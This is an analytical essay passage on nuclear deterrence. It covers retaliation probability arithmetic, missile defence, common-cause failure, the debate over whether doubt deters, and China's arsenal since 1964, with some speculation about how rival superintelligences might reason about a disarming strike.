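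In both countries, a person probably still made the final decision on whether to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that a person should make this decision, a position the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in November 2024. That person might decide not to fire. Pimpale suggests that a president who had lost most of the country's weapons but few of its cities might prefer to negotiate.

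### Intercepting what is launched

Missile defences have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy the right ones in less than 30 minutes. The attacker can add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's.

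He expects AI to make missile defences better at predicting flight paths and telling warheads from decoys. But training an AI to recognise enemy decoys requires good data on them, and the enemy can falsify that data by changing what it shows in missile tests. A country could also avoid missile defences altogether, for example with a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that supposedly travels thousands of miles.

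Pimpale calls present American defences "grossly inadequate", with only 44 interceptors that each have a 55% chance of success. He thinks AI could reduce costs enough for a superpower to put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit within a normal defence budget. He differs most from Winter-Levy on cost, which Winter-Levy thinks will continue to favour the side launching the missiles.

Pimpale's figures for today show why defences become more useful after a first strike. Suppose each interceptor succeeds or fails independently and decoys have no effect. The 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of 300 warheads, so about 276 would arrive. If a first strike had left only 30 warheads, about ten would arrive. If it had left 12, the defender could fire three or four interceptors at each, and on average fewer than one would arrive. Reducing the surviving warheads from 30 to 12 cuts the number that arrive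 by more than 90%.

This is why Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan. An attacker with good defences does not have to destroy every weapon on the ground, which weakens Winter-Levy's argument that the first strike would have to be nearly perfect. However, both define failure as a few warheads landing on cities.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the weaker side has N weapons. Each has a chance s of surviving the first strike, and the defences have a chance d of stopping each one that takes off. The arrival probability of a single weapon is

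a = s(1 − d)

If everyone receives the order to launch, the expected number of arrivals is Na. The chance that a single weapon fails to arrive is 1 − a, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − a)^N. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^N

Both results have to be multiplied by r, the chance that someone gives the order and the crews receive it.

This example does not describe any real force. Suppose the order is certain to get through (r = 1), one weapon in ten survives the first strike (s = 0.1), and the defences stop nine-tenths of the survivors (d = 0.9). Then a is 0.01. With a force of 300 weapons, an average of three arrive, and the chance that at least one arrives is 95%. With 24 weapons, that chance is only 21%.

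| Arrival probability of each weapon | Weapons needed for a 95% chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The number of weapons needed is roughly three divided by each weapon's probability of arriving. If an attacker makes each weapon ten times less likely to arrive, by destroying more on the ground, intercepting more, or both, the weaker side needs about ten times as many. A state with a few dozen weapons may be secure against one opponent and nearly helpless against another whose AI has improved both its sensors and its interceptors.

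The chance that at least one weapon arrives cannot exceed r. If r is 70%, the 300 weapons have a 67% chance of at least one arrival, and adding weapons cannot raise this above 70%. A country in that position would do better to improve its command system or arrange for its crews to act without orders than to build more weapons.

What the attacker fears determines whether to measure the expected number of arrivals or the chance of at least one. Winter-Levy described two views. Most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. US governments have long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker who holds the first view cares mainly about whether anything arrives, while one who holds the second also cares how much. Three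 expected arrivals may not deter the second attacker if it stands to gain a lot.

### When the weapons fail together

The formula assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. Real weapons share submarines, bases, radio links and designs, so they often survive or fail together.

Suppose 200 warheads each have a 1% chance of arriving. If each has its own launcher, there is an 87% chance that at least one arrives. If all 200 are on one submarine with a 10% chance of survival, that chance falls to about 10%, though about 20 warheads would arrive if the submarine survived. The expected number of arrivals is two in both cases. With ten such submarines carrying 20 warheads each, the chance of at least one arrival is about 60%.

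A single discovery can expose weapons that are thousands of miles apart. If an AI finds a way to detect one submarine of a certain type, it can probably detect the rest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one discovery exposes all 300 weapons in the earlier example and lets the attacker destroy them. The chance that at least one weapon arrives then falls from 95% to 76%. Building 300 more weapons of the same kind would raise it to almost 80%, but no number of them could raise it above 80%.

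*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, illustrates how quickly one advance could undermine a whole submarine fleet. It assumes, but does not forecast, that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's worth of advances. Before its first deployment, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then face sensors that its designers had not expected until about fifty years after its retirement.

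A country may also be unable to replace its weapons before a rival can disarm it. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop that ability. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years.

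The weaker side may not know about the discovery. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals would see an attacker filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and could respond. They might not notice if the attacker's AI became much better at interpreting data it already collected. A force could then look as safe as before even though its chance of survival had fallen to almost nothing.

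Common-cause failure can also hurt the stronger side. If its interceptors all use the same software, a decoy that fools one may fool them all. In the earlier example, there was a 21% chance that at least one of the 24 weapons would arrive. If there is a 20% chance that decoys defeat the whole defence, that chance rises to about 36%. A weaker side with good decoys may therefore gain more from them than from a few extra warheads.

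### Why unlike weapons help

One discovery may expose every weapon of a kind, so a country can protect itself by having several kinds. The United States has three, while Britain has only submarines. The table uses the same illustrative chances as before, with a 20% risk that a discovery exposes all the weapons of one kind. With two kinds, each has a separate 20% risk.

| Force | Chance that at least one weapon arrives |
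|---|---|
| 300 of one kind | 76% |
| 600 of one kind | 80% |
| 150 of each of two kinds | 86% |
| 300 of each of two kinds | 94% |

Dividing 300 weapons between two kinds does more good than building another 300 of the original kind. With only one kind, the chance of losing everything is 20% however many weapons there are. With two kinds, that happens only if both discoveries occur, which has a 4% chance.

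This works only if the risks are separate. Pimpale points out that the same radar satellites could search for both trucks and submarines. If one discovery exposed both kinds, the chance that at least one of the 600 weapons arrived would again be no more than 80%. A country choosing a second kind of weapon should therefore ask which sensors, defences and computer systems would have to fail for it to work. Unlike a new missile, a torpedo such as Poseidon would be safe from interceptors in space, though sensors that find submarines might still detect it.

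The command system needs the same variety as the weapons. If three kinds of weapon receive launch orders over one network, they can all become unusable when that network fails. Britain's letters of last resort help because a submarine's commander can follow them without a link to London.

An AI lead makes the risks to the weaker side's arsenal less likely to be independent, because the same research effort may produce several discoveries at once. A stronger superintelligence could look for submarines, design interceptors and search for software flaws in parallel. Winter-Levy replies that it would still face the laws of physics and would have to succeed at everything together. This argument is more persuasive if the weaker side relies on several physical obstacles, such as seawater, deep rock and distance, than if it relies on one secret that a better mind could work out.

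A weaker superintelligence would face a version of this problem in its own design. It could station a copy of itself with every weapon, so that cutting the links between them would not prevent retaliation. But the copies would share the same flaws, so a trick that deceived one might deceive them all. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) lists the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure as one of three main factors in nuclear risk. The weaker superintelligence might have to leave some of its weapons to quite different AI systems, or to people, and trust them to fire.

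## Whether the stronger side's doubt is enough

The arrival formula gives the chance that retaliation would succeed, but an attacker has to act on its own estimate of that chance. It may not know how many weapons its opponent has, where they are or whether anyone would fire them. Some strategists think this doubt is enough to deter an attack, while others think the weaker side has to make retaliation nearly certain.

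### Bundy's two premises

In *The Bishops and the Bomb* (The New York Review of Books, June 1983), McGeorge Bundy made the best-known case for relying on doubt. His argument, which he called existential deterrence, rests on the premises that even a few thermonuclear weapons would do intolerable harm and that no leader can be sure of escaping them.

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), a study of Chinese nuclear strategy, quotes Bundy's view that safety from nuclear weapons requires "a kill rate very near 100 per cent", and that anything less is good enough, at best, for deterrence. Even if a defence achieved the remarkable feat of stopping 95% of 300 warheads, 15 would still arrive.

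Bundy, writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, assumed that each would keep enough "survivable strength" that no leader could imagine disarming the other completely. His followers sometimes drop this condition. Two years later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg required less than this, arguing that the mere existence of nuclear forces makes governments cautious because any armed conflict might escalate into nuclear war. Twenty missiles in known silos would meet Trachtenberg's standard but probably not Bundy's.

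The British strategist Lawrence Freedman called Bundy's argument "immensely seductive". If Bundy is right, a country need only make sure that its weapons are not vulnerable, provocative, prone to accidents or an obstacle to arms control. It can stop worrying about how many weapons it has and where it aims them.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, had challenged both premises in the late 1950s. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he argued that deterring an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it. He thought the then-popular view that ten hydrogen bombs would deter any aggressor owed its appeal to a hidden assumption that all ten would arrive. He argued that they probably would not, and that even a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage from ten bombs tolerable.

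### Doubt as a strategy for the weak

In the mid-1990s the political scientist Devin Hagerty applied a similar idea to India and Pakistan and called it "first strike uncertainty". To deter a pre-emptive strike, he wrote, a country only has to plant "a seed of doubt" in the minds of the attacker's leaders about whether they can destroy all its weapons before it retaliates. Avery Goldstein, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, argued in a 2000 book that China could deter stronger powers in this way despite its weak nuclear forces.

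Wu asks "how uncertain is enough?" instead of the Cold War question of how many weapons are enough. He accepts that doubt helps to deter but thinks Avery Goldstein is too optimistic, because the stronger side may have too little doubt. A leader who is 99.9% sure of success still has some doubt, and might attack anyway. Wu also rejects the opposite view, which he attributes to Lieber and Press, that the United States could disarm China. He thinks they unreasonably assume that American intelligence is perfect.

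Wu measures first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation. This probability starts just above zero for a country that has only tested its first bomb and reaches 100% with assured retaliation. The threshold for deterrence lies somewhere in between. Wu looks in the historical record for the point at which leaders began to take a country's retaliation seriously, and does not try to calculate the threshold.

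He concludes that adversaries do so once a country can deliver its weapons and can protect some by moving and hiding them. Adversaries usually cannot find out whether the weapons are ready for use, so they probably assume the worst. The country's own leaders know more about its weaknesses and may demand more. China's leaders also wanted their forces to be able to launch independently.

Assured retaliation is a much higher standard, because it has to hold even after a surprise attack on a force at its normal level of readiness. Wu lists four ways to achieve it:

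- build a very large number of weapons;
- keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times;
- keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning;
- keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random.

A country that can do none of these can threaten only uncertain retaliation. Wu argues that China accepted this and relied on the uncertainty, which let it manage with fewer weapons. The United States saw uncertainty as a danger and built a larger arsenal so that its forces could cope with whatever went wrong.

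The weaker side creates doubt mainly by hiding its weapons. Even imperfect hiding helps, because the attacker cannot tell what it has missed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there was no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. But Wu warns against concluding from this that the United States could not find China's missiles, because American intelligence has put far more peacetime effort into watching them than it put into watching Iraq's. A superintelligence that had studied its rival for years would be even better prepared.

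### A 5% chance of losing ten cities

Gallois's inequality suggests an answer to Wu's question. As in the earlier example of the small neighbour, a 5% chance of losing ten cities is an expected loss of half a city. An attacker that counts only expected loss will strike for any gain worth more than that, and half a city is a small loss to accept for eliminating a nuclear rival. If retaliation would also deprive the attacker of its gain, the break-even gain rises only slightly, to about 0.53 cities, because the attacker would still have a 95% chance of keeping it.

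Most leaders would probably consider losing ten cities more than ten times as bad as losing one, since a country that has lost one city can use the rest to recover. Suppose a leader considers it a hundred times as bad. A 5% chance of losing ten cities is then five times as bad as the certain loss of one, and the leader will not strike unless the expected gain is at least that large.

| Chance of losing ten cities | Break-even gain if the attacker counts only expected loss | Break-even gain if ten cities are a hundred times as bad as one |
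|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 cities | 1 city |
| 5% | 0.5 cities | 5 cities |
| 20% | 2 cities | 20 cities |
| 50% | 5 cities | 50 cities |

A small doubt is therefore enough to restrain an attacker that dreads catastrophe or has little to gain. Bundy's sane leader is an extreme case, with a threshold close to zero, because to that leader no prize is worth any real chance of nuclear retaliation. The threshold is 40% for an attacker that counts only expected loss and hopes to gain the equivalent of four cities. Wu's historical method can show how much doubt was enough for particular governments in particular disputes, but a superintelligence that feared different things and had more to gain might have a very different threshold.

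Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, wrote that deterring the Russians took "only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation", though reassuring the Europeans took 95%. His rule suits a large arsenal better than a small one. If retaliation would destroy 100 cities, a 5% chance of it means an expected loss of five cities. A force that can destroy only ten cities needs a 50% chance of retaliation to threaten the same expected loss. So a minimum deterrent may need a higher chance of retaliation than a large arsenal does, unless the attacker sees little difference between losing ten cities and losing 100.

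Dread of catastrophe can also encourage an attack. Suppose the stronger side sees a 5% chance of losing ten cities if it strikes now, but a 10% chance of losing them in a later war if it leaves its rival alone. Striking halves the risk, and the more its leaders dread the loss, the more attractive striking becomes. Doubt restrains them only if striking looks riskier than waiting. Bundy could reasonably assume that it did for two superpowers whose forces would both survive an attack. The assumption is less safe when one side fears what its rival's AI might invent next.

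### Whether anyone has tested the idea

Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, accused believers in existential deterrence of assuming that everyone shares their fears. He was replying to Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, who thought the United States was deterred by the prospect of even one nuclear explosion on its soil, and that other countries undoubtedly were too. Barnett agreed that five or ten explosions might well deter the United States, but he saw no evidence that the same number would deter other governments.

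He pointed out that Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. In 1918 the new Soviet government signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up 34% of its population and 54% of its industry.

These examples are weaker than they look. The heaviest bombing of Germany and Japan came after they had committed to a war, whereas a leader considering a first strike can avoid retaliation by doing nothing. The Soviet government gave up land and people to get out of a war it was losing, which is different from having them destroyed. But it put its own survival ahead of keeping a third of the population, and a government with those priorities might risk several cities for a large enough prize.

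In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe describe an "existential deterrence bias", a tendency among scholars to assume, without assessing the evidence, that nuclear weapons deter. Historians commonly count France as a nuclear power from 1960 or 1964, yet Pelopidas and Philippe found that no relevant ally or adversary believed its nuclear threats were credible before 1974. Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the French Atomic Energy Commission, had already warned de Gaulle in July 1959 that a small number of weapons could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence".

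The idea that doubt is enough to deter an attack is hard to test because peace has many possible causes. If a strong country does not attack a weak nuclear power, it may have feared missing a few weapons, or it may never have wanted to attack. A good test needs a government that seriously considered a disarming strike, expected to destroy nearly everything, and left records showing that it held back because of the small remaining risk. Without such cases, critics cannot show that doubt is too weak to deter, and decades without a nuclear attack do not prove that it works.

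### What a better model can remove

All this research concerns human governments, so applying it to two superintelligences is conjecture. The stronger one would know what it needed to measure: how many weapons its rival had, where they were, how reliably they worked and how quickly someone would order a launch. It could estimate these more accurately than human analysts could, using fuel deliveries, crew movements and faint signals that they would overlook.

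A more accurate estimate of the chance of retaliation can discourage an attack as well as encourage one. Suppose the weaker side's secrecy leads its rival to fear a 30% chance of losing ten cities, an expected loss of three. If the true chance is 3%, a perfect estimate would cut the expected loss to 0.3 cities. If it is 60%, a perfect estimate would raise the expected loss to six. Better modelling by the stronger side is therefore dangerous to a weaker side that is bluffing, but it can strengthen deterrence when the stronger side has underestimated the chance of retaliation.

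Wu suggests that uncertainty makes both sides cautious, partly because each tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while seeing its own clearly. A superintelligence that understood its rival's weaknesses as well as its own would not make this mistake. It would also have less need to assume the worst about weapons whose condition it could work out.

A weaker side that expects its rival to discover its secrets has good reason to aim for assured retaliation. It might even reveal part of its force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under arms control treaties that required them to exchange the numbers and locations of their weapons. Revealing a weapon's location is useful only if the weapon can survive an attack, so a side with a few vulnerable missiles could not safely do this. Barnett also warned that small arsenals tempt opponents to look for ways to neutralise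 them. A stronger superintelligence would have less to find out about 20 missiles than about 2,000.

Some doubt remains however well the attacker reasons. Suppose the weaker side moves 20 launchers among 200 shelters every night and uses a physical random process, such as radioactive decay, to choose the shelters. The attacker could not deduce which shelters were occupied, so it would have to see the launchers or destroy all 200 shelters. Random movement therefore protects better against an attacker that is ahead in reasoning than against one that can build far more satellites and missiles. Wu thinks constant random movement is very hard to achieve in practice.

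The stronger side also cannot fully rehearse a disarming strike. It can follow submarines for years, shoot down its own test missiles and practise cyberattacks on copies of its rival's computers, but only a real war would show how everything works together against an opponent that is fighting back.

This limits how confident a careful attacker can be. Suppose its simulations predict no retaliation at all, but it thinks there is a 5% chance that they contain a serious mistake. If they do, retaliation has a 60% chance of arriving. The overall chance is

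0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

or 3%. Running the same simulations a million more times would not reduce it, because every run would contain the same mistake. The attacker would need new evidence from the real world, and its rival might notice it gathering some of that evidence.

A 3% chance of losing ten cities may not be enough to deter the stronger side. The expected loss is 0.3 cities. That risk might stop a cautious human government, but a superintelligence that counted only expected loss would accept it for a modest gain.

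### Weapons the stronger side has not foreseen

The stronger side can measure and simulate only the weapons it has thought of. The weaker superintelligence might have invented something else, such as a new way to hide missiles or sabotage it has already planted in the stronger side's industry. The stronger side would know this was possible, even if it did not know what to look for.

The stronger side could still use experience to estimate roughly how likely it is to be surprised. If three of the weaker side's last twenty major projects had surprised it, it would have reason to expect more surprises. The weaker side could maintain this doubt by occasionally revealing an invention that the stronger side had failed to predict, preferably one that it did not need for retaliation.

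As the stronger side's lead grows, its doubt about known quantities will probably shrink first, because better sensors and models directly reduce it. Its doubt about unknown inventions may last longer, depending on why the other side is weaker. If the weaker side has an equally good AI but fewer chips, its best ideas may be just as surprising, although it will have fewer of them. If it has too few factories, it may be unable to build what it invents.

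A large gap in reasoning is more dangerous, because the stronger AI may already have considered most of what its rival could invent. It might run a copy or an imitation of its rival to see what it designs. The copy would not know the results of experiments in the rival's laboratories, so some doubt would remain. But the stronger side might reasonably conclude that the remaining chance of a devastating surprise was very small.

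An unknown weapon is also a poor basis for a threat. Bundy's argument relied on a kind of harm that every leader understood, whereas a stronger side that suspects a hidden weapon does not know how much damage the weapon could do. The weaker side could demonstrate it, but the stronger side could then start work on a defence.

The suspicion might even provoke an attack. Suppose the stronger side thinks there is a 3% chance that the weaker side has a devastating hidden weapon today and a 15% chance that it will have one next year. If the stronger side also expects war eventually, waiting a year makes it five times as likely to face the weapon in that war. To deter an attack by the threat of surprise, the weaker side would also have to persuade the stronger side that war was avoidable or that the danger was not growing.

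## A small arsenal against a growing rival: China since 1964

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. For decades afterwards, it made little effort to match the far larger arsenals of its opponents. In the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than fifty times as many warheads as China. No other country has relied for so long on a small force of its own against such strong opponents, so China offers the best available test of whether a little doubt about escaping retaliation is enough to deter a stronger opponent.

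### Why Mao and Deng wanted only a few

Mao Zedong wanted the bomb mainly so that stronger countries could not threaten China with theirs. In 1950, during the Korean War, he admitted that China could do nothing about an American atomic attack. In a 1956 speech, he said that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

Mao did not think China needed many nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) attributes this to the gap between China and the superpowers, which looked too wide to close. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". In 1967 he reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six atomic bombs.

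Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, kept the policy. In 1978 he told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to strike back, but in 1981 he added that China would have more if its opponents had more. In 1983 he told the Canadian prime minister, "If they want to destroy us, they themselves will also suffer some retaliation," a remark quoted in a 2010 article on Chinese strategy by the political scientists Fravel and Medeiros.

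Neither leader left any known account of how many missiles had to survive or how much damage was enough. Fravel and Medeiros infer from the leaders' remarks that both men thought the threshold was low. In *China's Nuclear Rise*, Wieninger (2025) puts the older Chinese standard at five to ten of an opponent's major cities. Gallois had wanted France to be able to strike about 30.

China's leaders also had narrower aims for nuclear weapons than the superpowers did. They wanted to prevent nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail, not to win battles, so they didn't need to match an enemy at every stage of a war. After the 1964 test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that keeps such a promise doesn't need weapons for a first strike, but it must be able to retaliate after suffering one.

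Deliberate choice only partly explains why China's arsenal stayed small. Another reason may be that few people were in a position to argue for a bigger one. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 nearly halted military research, and by 1969 the army's main research academy had lost 70% of its authorised staff. The armed forces probably did not produce a systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. Until then, weapons scientists largely decided what to build, and nobody could openly question Mao's or Deng's ideas.

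### What the force could do

China had about 75 warheads in the mid-1970s and perhaps 151 in 1985, according to estimates collected by Fravel and Medeiros. Its early missiles could reach the Soviet Far East and possibly American bases in Asia. The DF-5, the first that could reach Moscow or Washington, entered service in the early 1980s. China reportedly had only four DF-5s in the early 1990s and about twenty later that decade.

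China's nuclear forces would have been easy targets for a first strike. The DF-5s stood in fixed silos, and their crews had to load them with dangerous liquid fuel before launch. Crews kept most of the shorter-range missiles in caves and would have had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them. The bombers had no shelters, and China's only missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to warn it of incoming missiles.

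China made retaliation slower still by keeping its forces off alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy*, one command controlled the warheads and another the missiles, and crews trained to bring them together after an attack. This protects against accidents and disobedient officers, but it gives an attacker more to disrupt, because the warheads, the missiles and the roads between them all have to survive. Wu (2019) said that China put political control ahead of survivability.

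Even the mobile missiles were easier to target than the word "mobile" suggests. Wu describes a launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, as a convoy of six vehicles that could fire only from sites surveyed in advance. In peacetime, the missiles were kept in garrisons or underground, where they were exposed to a surprise attack.

### "Minimum means of reprisal" or "assured retaliation"

Scholars disagree about whether China's leaders were content with this. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, argued in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that they believed a few weapons could deter attack, and that changes in the size or readiness of the force made little difference. In his account, the vulnerability did not trouble them much, since an enemy would fear even a small chance of retaliation.

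Fravel and Medeiros prefer the term "assured retaliation". They think China's leaders always wanted a force that would survive an attack, but for decades lacked the expertise and institutions to work out what that required. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, who soon became defence minister, called for missiles that could survive a surprise attack and take less time to prepare. Fravel and Medeiros also object to Lewis inferring the leaders' beliefs from the size of the force, and rely instead on the leaders' own words.

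If Lewis is right, better American sensors should not have alarmed China much, because its retaliation had never been certain. If Fravel and Medeiros are right, China should have responded to them as soon as it had the means, and continued until it could count on being able to retaliate.

The documents do not settle whether China sought assured retaliation or only a chance of retaliating. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that China needed *qima de huanji shouduan*. Fravel and Medeiros translate this as "the minimum means of counterattacking". Wu translates *qima* as "rudimentary" and concludes that Nie expected retaliation to be possible rather than assured. Lewis's and Wu's reading fits what China built in its first thirty years, when it tolerated weaknesses it could have reduced. "Assured retaliation" better describes the period since the mid-1990s,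 when China began working steadily to make its arsenal survivable.

### Could the United States have disarmed China?

In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was gaining nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy an opponent's arsenal without suffering retaliation. Wu interprets them as arguing that the United States could also use this ability to coerce China.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument to nuclear arsenals in general. Countries have protected their weapons mainly by hiding them and by hardening them in silos and tunnels. Lieber said in a talk that better remote sensing had made hiding less effective, and more accurate weapons had made hardening less effective. A silo can withstand a warhead that lands some distance away, but not one that lands almost on top of it. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States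 should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine whether China could have retaliated after a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and Wu took this to mean that China had a very low standard for effective deterrence.

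The arrival formula gives a rough idea of how exposed the force was. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), China had an estimated 155 warheads for land-based missiles around 2010, and about 50 of those missiles could reach the continental United States. The table combines that figure and the earlier ones with two invented arrival probabilities. The calculation is not Wu's.

| Missiles able to reach the continental United States | Chance that at least one arrives, if each has a 1% chance | Chance that at least one arrives, if each has a 5% chance |
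|---|---|---|
| 4 (early 1990s) | 4% | 19% |
| 20 (late 1990s) | 18% | 64% |
| 50 (about 2010) | 39% | 92% |

Even in the right-hand column, an American president who attacked in the early 1990s would have had about a four in five chance of escaping retaliation. The real chance may have been higher, since missiles in similar silos under one command tend to fail together.

Wu, Lieber and Press all doubt that China could have counted on retaliating. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States had a usable advantage, while Wu thinks the remaining uncertainty about retaliation was enough to deter an American attack. It is hard to tell from the history who is right, because from the early 1970s until the end of the Cold War, Washington treated China as a partner against the Soviet Union and had almost nothing to gain from attacking it. In Gallois's terms, the stake was so small that a very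 weak threat could have outweighed it.

Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, writes, however, that the United States had long resisted acknowledging that each country was vulnerable to the other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) treated it as an open question whether the United States should preserve its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese attack. They quote Chinese experts who complained that Washington would not answer even the simple question of whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. Chinese planners thus had good reason to prepare for the possibility that Lieber and Press were right.

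### Trucks, submarines and a vaguer promise

Lieber and Press had predicted that China would respond with larger forces and more offensive plans. At first, China mostly tried to make its weapons harder to destroy. In the mid-2000s it deployed solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews could move by road and did not have to fuel before launch. In 2018, state media said the military had built 5,000 km of tunnels for hiding and moving its missiles, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. Wu points out that an attacker can trap the missiles inside by bombing the tunnel entrances.

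China also built submarines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2023) reports that China had apparently refitted all six of its newer missile submarines with a longer-range missile, the JL-3. They can now threaten more of the United States from waters close to China, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them. China's bombers had also recently regained a nuclear role.

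Another response required no new weapons. The United States was developing conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy Chinese nuclear forces, and China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first seemed to rule out a nuclear reply to an attack that used only those missiles. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, found that China was deliberately leaving some doubt about how it would respond to such an attack. They studied more than sixty articles in a Chinese military journal and interviewed military and civilian experts, but could not interview planners from the missile force.

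Doubt about China's no-first-use pledge could help China keep a small arsenal by making a conventional attack on it riskier. But if the United States suspected that China would drop the pledge in a crisis, it might plan to strike China's missiles even earlier. Chinese military writers have been inconsistent about the pledge. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) cites a military text that rules out a nuclear response to conventional attack, while Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cites a 2004 text suggesting that leaders might consider first use if they faced a threat to their existence.

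Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its strategy and add a modest number of missiles and warheads. Talmadge similarly wrote in September 2019 that China seemed largely to be trying to make its small arsenal more survivable. The expansion that followed was larger than either assessment suggested.

### The silos and the warhead count

In 2021 outside analysts discovered three fields of new missile silos, hundreds in all, at Yumen, near Hami and near Ordos. After decades of hiding its missiles, China was building launch sites that anyone with satellite pictures could find.

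Silos can still make an attack difficult if the attacker cannot tell which ones are occupied, as with launchers moved among shelters. If 300 silos held only 100 missiles, an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would use 600 warheads to destroy those 100. The method fails if the attacker can identify the empty silos.

Cheng thinks China is also probably adopting what its military calls early warning counterstrike, a form of launch on warning. This brings the risk of false alarms, which China had avoided by keeping its forces off alert.

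Estimates of the stockpile have risen quickly since 2020, when the Pentagon published its first figure.

| Date | Pentagon | Independent analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | 320 |
| 2023 | – | About 410 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | About 500 |
| 2025 | – | About 600 |
| 2030 (projected) | More than 1,000 | 620 to 1,250 |

The two columns count somewhat different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020) explains that the Pentagon's first figure was from late 2019 and covered only "operational" warheads, so it may have left some out. Any missing warheads could account for part of the apparent tripling by 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) objects to the word "operational" because China probably stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. The Federation also could not reproduce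 the Pentagon's count without assuming that many of the new silos had warheads assigned to them.

Projections deserve even more caution. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2021) reports that in 1984 American military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected that China might have over 460 by 2020. Neither projection came true. The current projection has a better basis, because the new silos exist and the growth has already begun. By 2025, China had almost reached the bottom of the independent range for 2030, which comes from CNAS (2022).

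Some of the new force may not work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) describes a reported American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silo lids not fully operational and that some missile components might contain water instead of fuel. An attacker could safely ignore the faulty missiles only if it knew which ones they were, but that knowledge could make a disarming strike much easier.

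### Why China is building

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has not explained the expansion, and Cheng suggests that even Chinese officials may not know his reasons. Analysts have proposed explanations that differ greatly in what they imply about minimum deterrence.

One explanation is that China wants to be able to do the same damage as before but faces an opponent better able to prevent it. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* takes this view. The American lead would fall from about 11 to 1 to about 4 to 1 if China reached 1,000 warheads, but only a few warheads have to reach their targets for deterrence to work. The Chinese scholar Li Bin and Fiona Cunningham also see the expansion as a way to preserve China's ability to retaliate as American forces improve. If so, China is following the same logic as France with its 2026 increase, but on a larger scale.

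The size of the buildup casts some doubt on this explanation. An increase from 320 warheads to 1,000 is pure compensation only if China thinks each warhead's chance of reaching its target has fallen by about two-thirds. That is a large drop for one decade, although Chinese planners might already be allowing for better American defences they expect in the 2030s.

China's leaders may instead have started to demand more confidence that they could retaliate. Suppose each warhead has a 1% chance of arriving. China would need 92 warheads for a 60% chance that at least one arrived, and 299 for a 95% chance. Moving from uncertain towards assured retaliation could therefore triple the number of warheads it needed, even if the United States improved nothing. Wu's finding that retaliation was far from assured in 2010 makes this explanation plausible.

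Other analysts link the expansion to Taiwan. Gerald Brown, whom Cheng cites, thinks China wants to deter foreign intervention and gain more freedom in a conventional war. Americans might be less willing to defend Taiwan if any use of nuclear weapons could bring a devastating reply. David Logan and Phillip Saunders think China may also want to deter limited American nuclear use in such a war. The weapons would then do more than prevent an attack on China, and China could no longer calculate how many it needs from the number of cities at risk.

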